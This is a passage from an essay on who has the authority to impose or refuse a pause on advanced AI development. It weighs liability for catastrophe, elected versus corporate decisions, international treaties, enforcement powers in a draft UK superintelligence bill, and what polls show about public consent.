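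Extinction is even harder to insure against. An insurer could promise a quadrillion dollars if AI killed everyone, charge a penny for the policy, and still make a profit, because nobody would survive to make a claim. So a developer couldn't judge the risk from the premium.

Courts could try to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If one AI escape in a thousand would lead to a $20 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $20 billion to the damages for every smaller escape. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent escapes, but the court would need to know the odds, which nobody knows. The approach would also work only if smaller accidents happened before the catastrophe.

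## Who has the authority to impose a pause or a risk?

No one could pay compensation after human extinction, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to risk it. Supporters of a pause say a legislature should make that decision, rather than a company.

Suppose a chemical company wants to keep tanks of explosive gas beside a school. Its directors discuss the plan for a month, consult excellent engineers and vote unanimously to go ahead. The parents have no reason to treat this as settled, because the directors' vote shows only what the company wants. Now suppose the town council votes six to five to make the company move the tanks. The owner thinks the council is wrong, and the move will cost him money, but he ought to obey. He had a vote in the council election and a chance to speak, he can go to court, and he can campaign to vote out the six councillors next year.

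A law made in this way can bind the people who opposed it. They haven't consented, but the procedure counted them as equals and lawmakers have to answer to them. Developers' decisions lack this authority. Amodei may have thought harder about extinction than most legislators, but the people he puts at risk can't vote him out. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the British prime minister told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

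A developer could reply that a pause would need authorisation but AI development wouldn't. In a free country, an official needs authority to close a bakery, but nobody needs authority to open one.

People are free to open a bakery without permission, but that freedom has never extended to keeping explosives beside a school. Whether AI development is more like the bakery or the explosives depends on how risky it is. If LeCun is right that the risk is low, it is closer to the bakery, and a government would need a better reason than a majority vote to stop it.

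### Developers who ask for limits

Some developers have asked governments to restrain them, or at least said they would welcome it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, collects several such statements from early 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

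Companies have also promised to stop on their own. Sen. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Before Anthropic delayed its next model, Sanders complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a more detailed proposal that Amodei published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model, give independent evaluators the same access their own employees have, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block a model that failed independent tests. But Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want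 authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Casar has the stronger argument here, though Amodei has already conceded most of the point. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his models, so he accepts that the final decision shouldn't be his. But his promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes about its own product. The parents at the school wouldn't be satisfied if the owner of the tanks promised to move them once he became worried.

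### When an elected government says yes

Elected governments have had chances to stop AI development and have so far let it continue. If a vote can authorise a pause, it seems an elected government can also authorise a risk.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons listed the bill for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of passing, since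 bills from individual MPs rarely become law and this one had no government support.

"We will only encourage superintelligence," President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Sanders and Casar bill is in committee in both houses of Congress.

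Most legislatures have never voted on whether companies may risk human extinction, so they haven't approved that risk, just as a council that has never discussed the tanks hasn't approved them. Trump's speech is harder to dismiss, because he was elected and plainly approved of something, but it isn't clear what. In the same speech he announced that government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Under that usage, "super intelligence" includes existing chatbots that draft emails. A patient who agrees to an operation without knowing what "operation" means hasn't given informed consent, and it is similarly hard to treat this speech as a decision to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Americans.

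American voters have since elected a different Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. But any AI law would need to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a pause, an override would fall up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate.

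These rules protect whatever law is already in place, so today they protect developers. If Congress enacted a ban, the same rules would protect the ban, because a president who supported it could veto its repeal and would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto. A democracy can therefore follow its own rules and still allow a risk that most voters would stop, or keep a ban that most voters would lift.

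Authority can answer the objection that someone has no right to decide, but people who are likely to die because of the decision usually have other objections too. If the council voted unanimously to allow tanks with a 10% chance of exploding, the councillors would share the blame, but the parents' children would be in just as much danger. A unanimous vote to ban insulin because the councillors disliked needles would be just as bad.

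### People with no vote

The farmer in Malawi has no vote on whether to pause AI or accept its risks. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and the British less than 1%, yet he could die in a catastrophe that began in California, or of a disease that went uncured because of a pause there.

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, raises a cruder version of this objection. It asks who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the US Senate has no authority over Papua New Guinea. The Senate does lack that authority, but the bill doesn't claim it. Sanders and Casar would pursue a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. ControlAI, the British campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, has published the text as *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under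 that draft, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence.

A state doesn't need foreigners' permission to stop its own residents from endangering them. Suppose a factory owner wants to dump poison in a river that flows into the next country. If the upstream government forbids it, people downstream may pay more for the factory's goods, but nobody has ruled them from abroad. If the government allows it, it exposes them to poison they had no vote on. In this respect, the objection that foreigners had no say counts more against proceeding with AI than against pausing it.

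It still has some force against a pause. If the only factory able to make a certain drug were in Denmark, and the Danish parliament closed it because it might explode, patients abroad would die without the drug. The parliament wouldn't need their permission, but they could fairly complain if it never considered their deaths. A legislature that paused AI would owe foreign patients the same consideration.

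Governments that want to stop AI everywhere will need to influence other countries, but a national vote gives them no authority over those countries. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that an American ban must come with a policy to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). His group's draft bill would have Britain seek a treaty that allows its members to adopt measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". Those measures might be benefits, such as free access to approved AI systems, or they might be trade sanctions. A poor country that signs because it can't afford the sanctions has consented only in a weak sense.

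Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Malawi is represented there only through the African Union, and some G20 governments don't hold free elections. A treaty that included China would bind Chinese engineers who couldn't vote out the people who signed it, so the argument from authority doesn't fully support it. But a treaty without China would leave a main AI developer free to continue, which is what Amodei fears. Accepting only democratic signatories would therefore give up much of the safety that might justify a pause. It seems better to accept a treaty with imperfect authority, since the alternative leaves the decision to companies that have no authority outside their own organizations.

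### Inspectors and prison sentences

Enforcing a ban is a further imposition, partly on people who have endangered nobody. ControlAI's draft shows what enforcement might involve, though the version before Parliament may differ in detail.

| Power | What officials could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer registers | Make designated suppliers of AI computing record who gets it, how much, and for what purpose if they know | Officials may use the information only to enforce the Act |
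| Inspections | Enter premises and test AI systems without the company watching | No private homes, and only at a reasonable time |
| Suspension notices | Stop work that is likely to break the law and risks contributing to superintelligence | The notice must state a period, but there is no maximum |
| Emergency directions | Stop work even if nobody has broken the law or is likely to | Six months, renewable after a statement to Parliament |
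| Prison | Jail an individual for up to life | The court must consider his role and any steps he took to reduce the risk |

Researchers could not defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to produce benefits "of any kind", whether they had hoped to cure cancer or to get rich.

Most of this is less alarming than it sounds, because similar rules already apply elsewhere. Health inspectors enter restaurants, banks report suspicious payments, and people who buy explosives expect their names to be recorded. Under the draft, a climate scientist who rents AI chips would lose a little privacy. That loss matters, but even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would matter much more. An emergency direction is like an order to evacuate a street, which police can give without showing that the residents did anything wrong.

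The draft is weaker on oversight of officials. The home secretary could authorise an inspection or suspend a company's work without asking a judge first, so a minister who disliked a company could badly damage it before anyone reviewed the decision. Requiring a judge to confirm each suspension within a few days would fix much of this without making the ban less effective. One safeguard is worth copying elsewhere. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the home secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that they restrict no more than the threat requires, and review that evidence at least every six months.

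The American pause might restrict more people than its supporters intend. According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers systems that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning them until the new department was fully staffed and had made its rules. Read literally, the bill would stop a hospital from adjusting a large existing model to interpret its own scans. A government that wanted to respect patients' complaints would exempt such work.

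How intrusive enforcement has to be also depends on when it happens. While frontier training requires enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor a small number of buildings and leave everybody else alone. If training becomes cheap enough to do in a garage, they will have to monitor private property like that too. If a state used force to impose its ban abroad, its voters couldn't have authorised the danger to people living near the target.

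### "Strong public buy-in"

The best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence makes public agreement a condition for lifting the ban. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, published the short statement in October 2025. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

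One signatory, in Asia Times, describes the statement as a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. It is something in between, because the prohibition would have no fixed end date but could not be lifted until two conditions were met. Meeting both might not end it, since the statement includes no commitment to lift it at that point.

The institute complains that companies are building superintelligence without "broad public consent". But its statement makes "strong" public buy-in a condition for ending the prohibition, not for starting it. If "strong" means 60%, superintelligence would remain forbidden even if 55% of people came to want it. Yet the statement would have called for the prohibition even if only 30% had wanted it. By contrast, ControlAI's draft and the American bill, as summarized by its sponsors, would each impose a ban through ordinary legislation, and ordinary legislation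 could repeal it.

The obvious defence of the unequal treatment is that a risk of killing people should require more agreement than a delay. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the statement very well, because both conditions have to hold before the prohibition can end. Public buy-in therefore makes a difference only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe, and by then the risk that was the reason for demanding extra agreement should be mostly gone. In that situation, 45% of the public could keep the old man with the failing heart from a cure that nearly every expert considered safe.

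A better defence is that scientists can't decide by themselves what counts as safe. They might agree that superintelligence carries a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, but they would have no more right than a company to accept those odds for other people. The institute's release also mentions jobs, civil liberties and human dignity. Superintelligence could change all of these without killing anyone, and people should have a say in that.

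This shows that the public should decide, but not why the decision should require more than an ordinary majority. Legislatures routinely change people's jobs and liberties by ordinary majorities. Requiring broader agreement makes most sense while the remaining risk of death is serious, and the requirement should weaken as that risk falls. A fair version of the statement would also make the prohibition depend on public support, for instance by requiring a new vote every few years to keep it.

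### What polls can tell us

If public agreement matters, opinion polls are one place to look for it. A comment under the forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, cites an American poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

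The institute also organised the statement, so it isn't a neutral pollster. Still, even a badly worded question would be unlikely to reduce widespread enthusiasm to 5%. If the result is roughly right, developers can't claim that Americans quietly approve of their work. The result is much weaker evidence of support for a particular ban. Someone who wants proof of safety first may not want engineers imprisoned for 20 years, and may not have thought about who would die waiting for the proof.

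The elections of November 2026 are no clearer. In Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Lau and colleagues report that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. They conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that it is unclear what form this will take. The poll measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not what they wanted done about it. Someone who feared extinction could give the same answer as someone worried about electricity bills, or an electrician who hoped to wire the next data centre.

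Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures passed and restricted data centres, mainly because of utility costs, noise and strain on infrastructure. Crowell & Moring put the number that passed at over 40. On either count, these voters were deciding what companies could build near their homes, not whether anyone may build superintelligence elsewhere.

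A poll about accepting a pause would have to mention what people might lose with a pause and without one. It could ask: "Would you support a five-year pause if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 5%, but some seriously ill people died who would otherwise have been cured?" The pollster should also try other numbers, because someone who says yes when the starting risk is 10% may say no when it is 0.38%. The pollster would also need to ask people in Malawi as well as in Michigan. People who can already get good medical care may find it easier to wait for better care, while people who can't may doubt that better care will ever reach them.

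Even an excellent poll wouldn't give anyone the authority to impose a pause or a risk. People who answer a poll know that their answers bind nobody, and they usually answer without hearing the opposing arguments. A legislator, by contrast, has to defend her vote in public and can lose her seat over it. She can learn from polls that a law has little support, or that people care about something she has overlooked, but she still has to make the decision herself.

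Polls also give little information about the people with the most to lose from a pause. At the world's present death rate, about 37 of every 1,000 people will die within five years. If all 37 opposed a five-year pause and everyone else supported it, a poll would show 96% in favour.
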